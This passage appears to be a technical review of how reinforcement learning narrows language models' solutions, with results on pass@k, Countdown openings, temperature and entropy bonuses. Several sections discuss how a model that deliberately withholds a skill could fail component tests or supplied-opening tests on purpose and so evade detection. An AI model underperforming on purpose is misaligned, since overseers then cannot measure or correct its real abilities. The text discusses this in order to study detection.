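Averages can hide losses that are offset by gains elsewhere, so Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, compared models question by question. They sorted the questions into four groups: those solved at least once by both versions of a model, only by the version trained with reinforcement learning, only by the starting version, or by neither. Most comparisons used between 1,024 and 8,192 samples per question. The starting models were not pure base models, because they had mostly learned from a stronger reasoning model's written solutions.

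| Trained model | Kept | Gained | Lost | Solved by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 1.0, 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |

Every model tested lost more questions than it gained, but the ratio varied. ProRL-1.5B-v2 lost 3.6 questions for each one it gained, though it could still solve 93% of those its starting model could. The Phi model gained 16 questions and lost 23. Chance could easily explain this difference, because 39 fair coin tosses give a split at least that uneven about a third of the time.

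The clearest losses occurred on Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles. On a task about computing powers, the starting model solved every question within 32 samples, while the first version of ProRL solved 90% within eight samples but none of the remaining 10% within 1,024. On a graph-colouring task, by contrast, the same ProRL model solved every question within eight samples, while its starting model reached 90% only after 4,096. Dice problems were an intermediate case. The starting model solved none of them within four samples but all of them within 8,192, and training reduced the number needed to solve them all to 32.

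Wu and colleagues also prove that reward training could never lower pass@k if it multiplied the probability of every correct answer to a question by the same factor, and did so separately for each question. Real training differs from this ideal in at least two ways. It rewards only the correct answers it happens to sample, which is the mechanism Plyusov and colleagues describe, and an update on one question also changes the model's behaviour on others.

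Wu and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same problems, one with supervised training on written solutions and the other with the reinforcement learning method DAPO. On the Minerva benchmark, the DAPO model scored higher with one sample, at 41% against 36% for the supervised model. With 256 samples, the supervised model reached 67%, the starting model 63% and the DAPO model 55%. One likely reason is that the written solutions included approaches that the starting model would hardly ever sample.

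The study also found that randomness in individual tokens is a poor guide to variety in answers. ProRL's average token entropy rose from 0.44 to 0.52 during training, while the entropy of its final answers fell from 1.30 to 0.66. A developer who saw only the token figures might conclude that the model had become more exploratory, when its answers had in fact become more uniform.

### Gains that persist at large k

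Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) report a more favourable result in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, and then applied several stages of reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. The model scored higher after reinforcement learning than before it at every k from 8 to 128, on two years of AIME problems and two versions of LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. On AIME 2025, the gain shrank from 8.3 percentage points at k = 8 to 1.2 at k = 128, but on the newer version of LiveCodeBench it was still 5 points. On both versions, the final model solved more than ten problems that it had failed in all 128 attempts before reinforcement learning.

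This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can extend what a model solves within a realistic budget, but the curve ends at 128 samples, so it doesn't rule out the starting model overtaking the trained one beyond that. The developers of version 1.0 also reported gains that persisted as the number of samples grew, but with 2,048 samples on LiveCodeBench, Wu and colleagues found that it solved six problems its starting model did not and failed eight that the starting model solved. The same may not happen with version 1.1, which began from a considerably stronger model.

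The type of task also matters. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on Guru, a set of 92,000 problems from six fields. Whether the trained or base model did better at large k depended on the task, model size, temperature and top-p. On Zebra Puzzles, which are logic problems about working out who owns what from many clues, the trained models of both sizes solved more problems than their base models, even at large k.

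The researchers suggest that such puzzles are rare in pretraining data, which leaves more for reinforcement learning to teach. Their accuracy results fit this explanation: accuracy in mathematics, code and science improved even when the training problems came from another field, while logic, simulation and table problems needed training in their own field. But the training data included Zebra Puzzles, so the result shows what practice on a task can add to a model's ability at that task. It is little evidence of what happens to skills that training leaves out.

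### Gains and losses in the same model

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, observed both effects in one set of experiments. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT with GRPO on 48,000 mathematics problems, and a second copy of Qwen on the same problems plus 5,000 programming tasks. They then drew 1,024 answers to every test problem. The table shows Qwen's pass@1 followed by its pass@1024:

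| Benchmark | Base model | After mathematics | After mathematics and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 73.0%, 97.8% | 87.1%, 96.6% | 88.1%, 95.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 15.7%, 90.0% | 33.5%, 83.3% | 44.4%, 86.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0%, 76.7% | 24.0%, 83.3% | 31.2%, 90.0% |
| CodeContests | 19.7%, 63.1% | 25.8%, 63.7% | 31.6%, 60.5% |
| BoxNet | 3.8%, 34.0% | 9.9%, 51.0% | 11.2%, 67.0% |

Training raised pass@1 in every row, but pass@1024 rose in some and fell in others. After mathematics training, Qwen solved 25 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems, down from 27, and 25 of the AIME 2025 problems, up from 23. Gemma solved 18 of the AIME 2025 problems after training, down from 20. Of the 377 problems in CodeContests, the base Qwen model solved 238, the mathematics version 240 and the version with added programming tasks 228, although this last version had the highest pass@1 on programming problems.

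The AIME changes rest on very few answers. After training, Qwen no longer solved two AIME 2024 problems, one of which the base model had solved three times in 1,024 attempts and the other once. It gained two AIME 2025 problems, one with 24 correct answers and the other with one. Under a statistical test by Cheng, Huang and colleagues, neither change is distinguishable from chance. If a model's true success rate were one in 1,024 both before and after training, each test of 1,024 answers would still have a 37% chance of producing no correct answers.

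Some of the programming changes are far too large for that. One problem asks for the sum of the differences between all pairs in a list of up to 100,000 numbers. The base model solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts, at least once by sorting the list first, which makes the calculation fast. After training on mathematics and code, the model solved it in none of 1,024 attempts, because every program it wrote was too slow. On another problem, the trained model succeeded 74 times and the base model never did. In total, after the added programming practice, the model stopped solving 22 problems and started solving 12 others.

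To explain these shifts, Cheng, Huang and colleagues compared the methods Qwen used before and after mathematics training. They sampled 16 answers to each of 240 questions from both versions and had another language model group the answers by method. The average number of methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming question, the base model used three methods, while the trained model used only one of them in all 16 answers. But about 13% of the trained model's answers used a method that did not appear in the base model's 16. Such a method might still appear in a larger sample from the base model, so this doesn't show that training created it.

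They also built a mathematical model in which a policy first picks a strategy and then carries it out. In the limit of long training, the policy keeps only the strategies that work on the most training problems, with each problem weighted by its similarity to the new one. The relative probabilities of the remaining strategies are the same as before training. A new problem becomes unsolvable if none of its valid strategies remain, and easier if a valid strategy that was rare before training remains. The model therefore predicts both gains and losses without any new strategies, but it can't test whether training creates them because it assumes a fixed list.

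On BoxNet, a planning task in which a model has to move coloured boxes to their targets, Gemma's pass@1 fell from 9.1% to 7.3% after mathematics training, but the number of problems it solved within 1,024 samples rose from 16 to 30 of 100. The two scores diverged because Gemma became less reliable on the 16 problems it could already solve but began to solve 14 others. Neither model had been trained on BoxNet, so the gains are not limited to tasks in the training data.

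### Lucky guesses, decoding settings and other measures

With enough samples, a model can get full marks on a multiple-choice test by guessing. Cheng, Huang and colleagues also tested Qwen on GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions with four options each. The base model's pass@1024 was 100%, and mathematics training reduced it to 97.5%. Random guessing would reach 99% after only 16 attempts and practically 100% after 1,024. The trained model scored lower because it never chose the right option on a few questions, so the drop reflects more consistent answers rather than lower capability.

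AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so guessing is harder but still effective. Over 1,024 attempts at a given problem, random guessing would produce about one correct answer on average, and at least one with a probability of 64%. Three of the four AIME changes in Qwen involved one to three correct answers, which is about what guessing would produce. The fourth involved 24, which is clearly more.

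Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by hand. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they read the model's correct answers to problems it solved less than 5% of the time. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6 respectively, which is too few problems to settle which model solves more. The base models also overtook the trained ones on programming problems, which is stronger evidence because a program that passes a full set of tests is very unlikely to be a guess.

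Decoding settings can also change the comparison. Yue and colleagues found that the base model did worse at temperatures above 1, while the trained model stayed fairly stable, so high temperatures would favour the trained model. Top-p sampling may favour the base model, because the trained model's probabilities are more concentrated and its most likely token more often reaches the cutoff alone, which excludes every other token. The trained models may therefore miss some solutions only under these settings. Neither Yue and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues report their main comparison without top-p.

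The program that checks the answers can also distort the comparison. On Reasoning Gym, the starting model often gave a right answer in the wrong format, such as a fraction in mathematical markup. Wu and colleagues clarified the instructions and made the checker accept more formats. Without these changes, some problems would have looked newly solved after training when the model had only learned the expected format.

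Stricter measures address some of these problems. One of them, CoT-Pass@K, counts an answer only if both the reasoning and the result are correct. Wu and colleagues note that reinforcement learning looks better on this measure because it excludes correct answers reached through faulty reasoning. The drawback is that the reasoning has to be judged, usually by another model.

Another option is to count a problem as solved only if the success rate exceeds a threshold. At a threshold of 1%, the two AIME 2024 problems that Qwen lost would not have counted as solved before training, but the sorting problem would still count as a loss because its success rate fell from 37% to zero. A high threshold measures reliability and tends to favour the trained model. It is the wrong choice for surfacing suppressed behaviour because it excludes the rare successes that a developer is looking for.

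### What a failure at large k says about suppression

Training in all of these experiments rewarded correct answers, so a model that withheld a solution would have received less reward. Nothing in the results suggests that any of the models did this. The losses are best explained as narrowing, and their frequency cannot be used to estimate how often models withhold a skill on purpose.

Taken alone, the trained Qwen model's 1,024 slow programs for the sorting problem could mean that the model never learned the faster method, that training narrowed its outputs, or that the method was deliberately suppressed. The base model's 375 successes rule out the first explanation, but they don't distinguish between the other two or show whether the trained model could still use the method if prompted to. Comparing a model with an earlier version can thus reveal that a behaviour has disappeared, but explaining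 why requires other evidence.

Often no earlier version of the model shows the behaviour either. For tasks a model never solves, *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) proposes testing the component skills separately. A model that fails at the components probably lacks the skill. If it masters them but never produces a whole solution, it may have trouble combining them. In experiments with three small models, Qu found that reinforcement learning could fail even when a model had mastered every component, because no complete solution appeared during training. A modest amount of supervised practice in combining the components made substantial gains possible.

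These tests assume that the model performs as well as it can. A model that withholds a skill might also fail the component tests, and so appear to lack the skill altogether. If it doesn't connect those tests with the task it is avoiding, it might pass them and look like a model that has learned the parts but not how to combine them.

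## A controlled experiment on where solutions are lost and what brings them back

Repeated sampling can show that a trained model no longer produces a solution, but not where in the answer the model goes wrong. The model may never start the solution, or it may start and fail to finish. A hint at the beginning would help in the first case but do little in the second. In *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, Zhou and Li (2026) use a number puzzle to separate the two cases, then compare several ways of recovering the lost solutions, including a higher temperature and a changed prompt.

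### A puzzle with a complete list of solutions

In the puzzle, Countdown, the player must reach a target by adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing three or four given numbers, using each exactly once. With so few numbers, a program can try every possible expression and list all the solutions. Expressions that differ only in the order or grouping of a sum or product count as one solution. The full list lets the researchers measure coverage in the strict sense, the share of a problem's valid solutions that a model finds. Most tasks have no such list, so a tester can't tell how many solutions are missing.

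Zhou and Li group solutions by their opening, meaning the first number and the first operation. Take the task of making 24 from 4, 5, 7 and 9. The solutions 4 × 9 − 5 − 7 and 4 × 7 + 5 − 9 share the opening "4 ×", while (9 − 5) × 7 − 4 has the opening "9 −". A model that has written "4 ×" still has to pick the second number and get the rest of the arithmetic right. The probability of solving the problem through a given opening is therefore a product:

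P(solving through an opening) = P(choosing the opening) × P(finishing, given the opening)

Suppose a model chooses "9 −" in one answer out of 1,000 and then finishes correctly half the time, so it solves the problem this way once in 2,000 answers. A model that chooses "9 −" half the time but then finishes correctly only once in 1,000 attempts has the same overall rate. To tell the two apart, a researcher can write "9 −" at the start of the answer and let the model continue. The first model will then succeed half the time, and the second only once in 1,000 attempts.

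### How far training narrowed the solutions

Zhou and Li trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, with PPO and saved a copy every 25 steps. They tested the copies on 150 new problems, sampling 320 answers to each problem at a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.9. The untrained model rarely wrote its answers in the required format, so the main comparison starts at step 50.

Between steps 50 and 275, the share of correct answers rose from 5.1% to 28.5%, a factor of 5.6, although the paper's text gives "more than fiftyfold". Over the same steps, coverage of the valid solutions fell from 33.7% to 11.1%, with 95% intervals that are far apart. In a second model, which another developer trained with GRPO, accuracy also rose, from 12.1% to 42.9%, while coverage fell from 46.7% to 26.8%.

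By the paper's figures, slightly more than half of the total fall in the first model comes from 33 problems that it stopped solving altogether. At step 275 the model gave no readable answer to any of these problems in 320 attempts, and no correct one in 2,048. On the 58 problems that it solved at both steps, coverage dropped from 56.4% to 28.6%, which is a real loss of variety.

The test's token limit may partly explain that. Answers were cut off at 256 tokens, while training had allowed 1,024, so the model may still have been searching when it was stopped. When the researchers let it continue from its own failed attempts at these problems, without any arithmetic hint, it found a valid solution 11.7% of the time. But the GRPO model's coverage also fell, even though its test allowed 1,024 tokens, so the cutoff can't explain the whole effect.

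### Where the probability went

To find where in the answer the loss occurred, Zhou and Li took 1,530 valid solutions written by their solver and computed how likely the model was to write each token at steps 25 and 275. Between those steps, log-probability fell by an average of 4.50 nats per token before the first operation, compared with 0.28 for later tokens.

A nat is a unit of log-probability. Losing 4.50 nats divides a token's probability by e^4.50, or about 90, whereas losing 0.28 divides it by 1.3. These factors multiply from token to token. The openings in this test averaged about two tokens and lost 8.5 nats in total, a factor of about 4,900. The rest of the solution was longer but lost 3.1 nats, a factor of about 21. The GRPO model had a similar imbalance, losing 8.08 nats per token in the opening and 0.71 afterwards.

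The first number's typical probability fell the most, from about one in 5,400 to one in 10 million. In the worked example on temperature, a developer needed 8 million rollouts to benefit from a modest rise in temperature at roughly this probability. However, these probabilities apply to the solver's wording. If training also changed how the model phrases the start of an answer, that would make the solver's openings less likely without making the solutions rarer.

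### Supplying the opening

If the model can still finish solutions that it no longer starts, supplying the start should bring them back. Zhou and Li chose one or two workable openings per problem, wrote the opening into the model's answer (for example, "Let me try: 4 *") and let it continue. The step-275 model then solved the problem through the chosen opening in 21.2% of attempts, compared with 1.8% without this help. Supplying the whole first calculation raised the rate only a little further, to 27.6%.

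The gain is so large because supplying the opening sets the first factor of the product to one, leaving only the model's ability to finish. That ability improved during training, even as the model became less likely to start these solutions itself. With the same openings supplied, the completion rate rose by 10.7 percentage points between steps 50 and 275 (95% interval 7.3 to 14.3).

An opening also gives away part of the answer, so some of the gain could come from the hint. To check this, the researchers listed every possible continuation of each opening and found that 7.0% reach the target. The model reached it 21.2% of the time, three times as often. On the harder problems with four numbers, the model's rate was 4.9%, against 1.3% for the listed continuations, so much of the 21.2% comes from easy problems where little remains to be done after the opening.

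Smaller hints didn't work. In a related test, the model tried again after a failed attempt. Giving it only the first number left the rate at 1.5%, the same as simply asking it to retry, and giving it a general plan in words raised the rate to just 2.3%. With the GRPO model, an opening made of a number and an operation increased solutions of the chosen kind from 10.4% to 18.8%, but overall success fell from 43.4% to 35.4% because the opening steered the model away from the solutions it finds most easily.

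Zhou and Li also found 28 openings that the model had used in at least 5% of its answers at step 50 but in none of 320 at step 275. When they supplied these openings, the later model completed 52.9% of the attempts (95% interval 35.4% to 69.7%), close to the earlier model's 47.5%. For a wider set of 276 openings that never appeared in the model's samples, the completion rate was 8.7%. So solutions that the model once produced on its own are much easier to recover than those it rarely or never used.

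In *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, Kim and No (2026) found something similar with ordinary opening words such as "First" and "Let". They made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct begin its answers to school mathematics problems with its 20th most likely first word, which has an average probability of about one in 77,000. The model got 85.4% of the answers right, compared with 87.7% when it began with its most likely word. They calculated that even at a temperature of 2, a group of eight rollouts would contain the 20th word only about 1.4% of the time, whereas supplying the word takes only one attempt.

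The first word matters less on longer problems. Zhang and colleagues made their untrained model begin every answer with "Alright", the word its trained version usually starts with. This raised accuracy on competition problems from 10.0% to 13.2%, about a third of the gain from training. They then used the trained model's token wherever the two models' most likely tokens differed throughout the answer, and accuracy rose by another 5.2 points.

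None of these models had any known reason to resist a supplied opening. A model that withholds a skill could continue from "4 ×" and still fail on purpose, which would make it look like a model that can't finish.

### Temperature, prompts and earlier versions of the model

A developer usually has no solver to supply workable openings, so Zhou and Li also tested remedies that do without one. They applied each to the step-275 model, drew 64 answers to each of 100 problems and compared the results with ordinary sampling, which gave a coverage of 11.1% and an accuracy of 27.8%. The table shows the changes in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets:

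| Remedy | Change in coverage | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for a different valid method | +1.4 (0.0 to 3.8) | +0.4 (−0.8 to 1.6) |
| Temperature of 1.0 instead of 0.7 | +1.6 (0.7 to 2.7) | −1.4 (−2.6 to −0.4) |
| Mixing in token scores from step 50 during the reasoning | +1.3 (0.4 to 2.6) | −0.2 (−2.0 to 1.8) |
| Blending in some weights from step 50 | +4.1 (2.0 to 6.9) | +2.6 (−0.9 to 6.5) |
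| Drawing half of the samples from step 50 | +10.0 (5.9 to 14.7) | −11.7 (−15.6 to −8.1) |

The changed prompt and the higher temperature did about equally well, and their intervals overlap too much to rank them. Zhou and Li's conclusion that surface-level prompting fails is too strong, since their interval includes gains of up to 3.8 points and they tried only one kind of request. Asking for another method also doesn't specify which opening to use, which is the information that made the supplied openings work. One advantage of the changed prompt was that it didn't detectably reduce accuracy.

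The table may also understate what temperature can do. In a separate test of 20 settings, with 320 answers to each of the 150 problems, coverage ranged from 10.8% to 19.4%. Coverage was highest at a temperature of 2.0 with min-p, a cutoff that drops every token whose probability is below a set fraction (here 5%) of the most likely token's. Accuracy at that setting was 23.8%, down from 28.4%. At the same temperature without any cutoff, accuracy fell to 0.9% and coverage was 14.7%. Switching off top-p, the usual cutoff, at the original temperature raised coverage from 10.8% to 13.8%, so top-p had been hiding some solutions. Still, no setting came close to the 33.7% coverage that the model had reached at step 50.

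Raising the temperature did not help in a similar test by Zhang and colleagues. Their trained model solved 61.4% of 120 competition problems within 256 attempts at a temperature of 0.6, and 59.1% at 0.8. The hybrid that combined the token choices of the trained and untrained models solved 67.5%. All three results used top-p sampling at 0.95, which limits how much a higher temperature can help.

The two most effective remedies in the table use an earlier version of the model. To make the blend, Zhou and Li replaced the weights in layers 20 to 28, near the end of the network, with the average of their values at steps 50 and 275. This increased coverage by more than a third, with no measurable loss of accuracy. Drawing half of the samples from the step-50 model increased coverage by more than twice as much, but it lowered accuracy, mostly because that model is right only about 5% of the time.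 The lower accuracy may not matter to a developer who wants to see a behaviour at least once.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs*, had already proposed sampling from several stages of training. They spread 64 attempts per problem over eight saved versions of a 7-billion-parameter model. Compared with 64 attempts by the final version, this raised the share of problems solved by more than 19 percentage points on AIME 2024, 13 on AMC and 4 on AIME 2025. Such methods need an earlier version that still shows the behaviour. Outside testers rarely have access to one, and none would exist if the model had withheld the behaviour from the start.

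Zhou and Li also tried spreading the samples evenly over all the workable openings. This raised coverage by 7.7 points over ordinary sampling (95% interval 4.8 to 10.9) for the same number of generated tokens. It gained nothing at step 50, when the model still varied its openings on its own. The method again relies on the solver to identify the openings that can lead to the target.

### Mathematics benchmarks and other ways of training

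Nobody can list every valid solution to an ordinary mathematics problem, so Zhou and Li instead measured how much the first calculation varies between answers on six benchmarks. They used its entropy, which is zero if every answer starts with the same calculation. They compared Qwen2.5 base models with versions trained further by reinforcement learning. Entropy fell by 30% in the 7-billion-parameter model and by 41% in the 14-billion-parameter model, while the share of problems solved within 64 attempts hardly changed in either.

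The researchers gave the trained model first calculations that the 7-billion-parameter base model had used but the trained model never produced in 64 samples. From these, it reached the right answer 85.0% of the time on GSM8K and 71.3% on MATH500, so it could still finish most of the solutions that it no longer started. In a further test on four-number Countdown problems, however, the later model's advantage in finishing shrank as more of the calculation remained. The shift in probabilities on the benchmarks was also spread over the early part of the answer, so a developer could not undo it by changing a single token.

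Some ways of training appear to avoid the loss. The table gives averages over the six benchmarks for models with 7 billion parameters:

| Model | Solved with one attempt | Solved within 64 attempts | Entropy of the first calculation (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 base model | 37.9% | 75.4% | 1.06 |
| The same after reinforcement learning | 51.0% | 76.0% | 0.74 |
| Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions | 52.6% | 79.5% | 1.24 |
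| OLMo-3 after supervised fine-tuning | 44.7% | 78.1% | 1.19 |
| OLMo-3 after training on preferences | 50.8% | 78.4% | 1.27 |
| OLMo-3 after reinforcement learning | 61.3% | 82.8% | 1.14 |

OLMo-3 is an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. By the end of training, it was much more accurate than it had been after supervised fine-tuning, and its first calculations varied almost as much. But the comparison leaves out the base model, so it can't show whether supervised fine-tuning had already reduced that variation.

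Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, did include the base model and found a large loss of variety in the training step after it. They measured how much 16 answers to the same prompt differ in meaning, across 15 tasks. The OLMo-3 line trained to reason in writing lost 62% of this variety during supervised fine-tuning, which used solutions written by only two other models. By the end of training it retained 38% of the base model's variety, and a second line, trained to answer directly, retained 34%. Models that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning retained 93% but were far less accurate, getting 50% to 61% of GSM8K answers right, compared with 93% for the finished reasoning model.

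The two findings are compatible, because Karouzos and colleagues compare final answers with the reasoning removed, whereas Zhou and Li look at how the reasoning begins. A model could reason in several ways and still produce the same final text. Even so, the staged training of OLMo-3 is weak evidence that a pipeline can avoid narrowing altogether. Karouzos and colleagues also tried to restore variety by making the reasoning models answer without written reasoning. This lowered accuracy on the harder tasks and left the answers about as varied as before.

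Zhou and Li got Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to find more of the valid solutions on Countdown by fine-tuning it on several solutions to each problem. With up to four solutions per problem, the model covered 70.9% of the valid solutions at an accuracy of 33.3%, whereas the GRPO model covered 26.8% at an accuracy of 42.9%. Even with one solution per problem, coverage was 47.1%, though accuracy was only 12.0%. They then trained the four-solution model with GRPO for another 500 steps. Over the last 100 steps, the average entropy of its answers was only 0.085 nats, so the model again had little randomness left for finding other solutions.

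## Higher temperature and randomness bonuses during training

A developer can also raise the temperature during training. At test time, a temperature that triples the rate of a rare behaviour gives three times as many examples but leaves the model unchanged. In on-policy reinforcement learning, a sampled success earns a reward and the update makes it more likely in later batches, so a small gain can compound. *Exploring Multi-Temperature Strategies for Token- and Rollout-Level Control in RLVR* (Zhuang, Zhou et al., 2025) draws the same distinction between training temperature, which affects what the model learns, and test-time temperature, which only reshapes its output probabilities.

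Suppose a behaviour has a probability of one in 100,000 and each training step draws 8,000 rollouts. The first success takes 12.5 steps on average. If every rewarded success doubled the probability, each wait would be half as long as the last, and the behaviour would reach 1% after about 25 steps. A temperature that triples the sampled rate would cut the total to about eight steps. GRPO weights such rare successes heavily, because the only correct rollout in a group of N gets an advantage of √(N − 1), which is 2.6 for a group of eight and 7.9 for a group of 64.

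Gains from training cannot compound until the first success appears. If the probability of success is one in 10 billion, the wait would be 1.25 million steps, and tripling that probability would still leave a wait of more than 400,000 steps.

### Entropy and its collapse

Entropy measures how spread out the next-token probabilities are:

H = −Σᵥ p(v) ln p(v)

The entropy of a model's next-token distribution is zero when one token is certain, about 0.2 nats when two tokens have probabilities of 95% and 5%, and 0.69 nats when two tokens have a 50% chance each. Researchers usually average it over all the positions in the model's rollouts.

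Entropy often falls early in reinforcement learning and can approach zero, which researchers call entropy collapse. The model then writes nearly the same answer every time, which gives GRPO little signal to learn from. Developers try to prevent this by sampling at a higher temperature or by adding an entropy bonus, which makes the training objective reward plus α times entropy. In their survey, Yang and colleagues call the bonus the primary mechanism for keeping a policy from becoming deterministic, and describe the exploration that temperature produces as broader but undirected.

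### Temperature settings in training

Some of the evidence for training at a higher temperature comes from Skywork-OR1, an open reasoning model. In *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained an early 32-billion-parameter version on mathematics, with 16 rollouts per prompt at a temperature of either 1.0 or 0.6. They tested both models on AIME 2025 at a temperature of 0.6. With training at 0.6, entropy either started very low or fell almost to zero within about 100 steps, and learning slowed and then stalled. With training at 1.0, entropy started higher and the model kept improving for longer, though entropy eventually fell there too.

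This shows harm from lowering the temperature below 1.0, the setting that leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, but not a benefit from raising it above 1.0. Both runs also used an automatic entropy bonus that kept entropy near 0.2, and took two update steps on each batch of rollouts. In separate experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model, He and colleagues found that entropy collapsed much sooner with two or four updates per batch than with one. Varying the group size between 4 and 16 made little difference.

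Zhuang and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion parameters at temperatures above 1.0. In a sweep of single temperatures, training converged satisfactorily only below about 1.4. On harder problems, they compared training temperatures of 1.0 and 1.2, measuring pass@256 at a test temperature of 0.6. The model trained at 1.2 scored 57.4% on AIME 2024 and 53.3% on AIME 2025, compared with 54.8% and 51.7% for the model trained at 1.0. Each benchmark has 30 problems, so both differences are smaller than one problem.

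A more selective method raised the temperature during training only at positions where entropy was already high. Compared with a fixed temperature of 1.0, it increased average single-try accuracy on AIME 2024 from 18.0% to 23.5%. But on AIME 2025 it reduced pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 tries, from 51.7% to 40.5%, below the untrained model's 44.4%.

A developer who doesn't know the right temperature can reduce the risk of a bad choice by using several for the same prompt. In one run, Zhuang and colleagues sampled some rollouts at 1.0 and the rest at temperatures between 1.8 and 2.1, well outside the workable range. The model did as well as one trained only at 1.0. When they raised the higher range to between 2.8 and 3.1, the model scored 0.51 instead of 0.56. The rollouts at 1.0 apparently included enough successes for the model to keep learning.

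### What an entropy bonus rewards

An entropy bonus acts on the model's probabilities directly. If the score of token v rises slightly, entropy changes at the rate

−p(v) × (ln p(v) + H)

The formula contains only probabilities, so a useful token and a useless one with the same probability get the same push. The push is also very weak for rare tokens. At a position with an entropy of 0.5 nats, it is more than 10,000 times weaker for a token with a probability of one in a million than for one with a probability of 10%. The formula is only a rough guide to a real model, because training changes weights that all tokens share, but it suggests that the bonus does little to surface a deeply suppressed behaviour.

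The bonus is also hard to tune. He and colleagues tried five fixed values of its weight, α, on a 7-billion-parameter model. At 0.0005 and above, entropy eventually shot up and the model broke down, while at 0.0001 entropy still fell towards zero. In another test with α at 0.001, entropy fell steadily on one set of mathematics problems and rose on another. They then adjusted α automatically during training, raising it when entropy was below 0.2 and lowering it when entropy was above. This prevented the collapse and improved test scores, but entropy remained unstable with four updates per batch. They suspect that the bonus, which covers the whole vocabulary, makes many unintended tokens more likely.

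In *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied words such as "wait", "however" and "perhaps", which often begin a new line of reasoning. During ordinary GRPO training, the model gradually stopped choosing these words when they were unlikely and wrote them mainly where it was already confident. Adding an entropy bonus made the model sample more words that were irrelevant to a mathematical solution, such as "cost" and "fine", without restoring the earlier pattern. Performance also collapsed sooner than without the bonus.

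Their alternative, Lp-Reg, protects only some unlikely tokens. At each position, it makes a filtered copy of the model's probabilities, using a min-p cutoff to drop tokens with less than 2% of the most likely token's probability. It then penalises the model for moving too far from this copy. The penalty grows without limit as the model's probability for any remaining token approaches zero. It applies only where the model sampled an unusually unlikely token that passed the filter, in a rollout with a negative advantage. Such a token may have been a sensible choice in an answer that failed for other reasons, and GRPO would otherwise make it less likely.

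The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, using the best score that each method reached during on-policy training:

| Training method | Qwen3-14B-Base | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57.4% | 48.6% |
| GRPO with an entropy bonus | 50.4% | 23.3% |
| GRPO with Lp-Reg | 60.2% | 52.5% |

Huang and colleagues tested the bonus at only one setting, α = 0.002. Because the bonus is so sensitive to its setting, a tuned or automatically adjusted one might have done much better. The evidence that the filter in Lp-Reg matters is clearer, since entropy exploded and performance collapsed when they removed it.

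The same filter makes Lp-Reg unsuitable for countering deep suppression. If the most likely token has a probability of 99%, Lp-Reg treats every token below about 2% as noise. The withheld token in the earlier worked example, at 0.0045%, would get no protection. Lp-Reg also acts only on tokens that the model samples, so it can preserve an uncommon token but can't restore one that the model almost never samples.

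### A higher temperature only at the start

Since early choices determine much of what follows, a developer can confine the extra randomness to the beginning of the answer. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Let It Calm*, set the temperature for the token at position t to

Tₜ = max(1 + 1.2 − e^(t/d), T_min)

The temperature starts at 1.2 for each answer and falls to a minimum of 0.1 for models with 1 or 1.5 billion parameters, or 0.8 for a 7-billion-parameter model. A larger d makes it fall more slowly, and d increases during training because answers get longer. After 100 training steps, d is 525, so the temperature drops below 1 after about 96 tokens and reaches the smaller models' minimum of 0.1 after about 390.

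The researchers compared this schedule with fixed temperatures of 0.6, 1.0 and 1.2. The schedule gave a higher pass@16 during training on all three models, though the advantage shrank when they drew 16 rollouts per prompt. They also let a model branch into several answers at different points in its reasoning, and found that early branches led to better majority votes than late ones. These results fit the Countdown experiments, in which training had mainly suppressed the openings.

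However, the schedule keeps the temperature at 1.0 for the first few tokens, to leave stock phrases intact. If training has narrowed the first words, as it did in Zhang and colleagues' model, the schedule adds no randomness there. Its peak of 1.2 is also modest, so a deeply suppressed token would remain unlikely.

Changing the temperature also means that the rollouts come from a different distribution than the policy being updated. A standard correction weights each token by its probability under the policy divided by its probability under the sampling distribution. A rare token sampled five times as often then counts for one-fifth as much. With exact weights, the average update towards that token would be the same as without the higher temperature, but spread over smaller, more frequent steps. Yang and colleagues capped these weights to keep training stable, and found that the correction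 mattered most for the worst of 16 answers. Zhuang and colleagues instead used the same temperatures in the update as in sampling, which worked better than updating at a fixed temperature.

### Varied wording and varied action

More randomness in the words doesn't necessarily lead to different behaviour, because two sentences can share hardly any words and still describe the same action. A one-word change can also matter a lot. *DORA Explorer* (Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino, 2026) gives the example of "open the wooden door" and "open the wooden box", which send a player in different directions.

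The DORA method requires no training. When the model selects exploration, it lists 20 possible actions at once, and the program discards any already tried in the same situation. The program scores each remaining action by the average likelihood of its words, minus a penalty for uneven likelihood, then draws one at random, favouring high scores.

The table shows average scores, as a percentage of the maximum, on TextWorld, a set of cooking games played through text:

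| Model | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 1.5 | DORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
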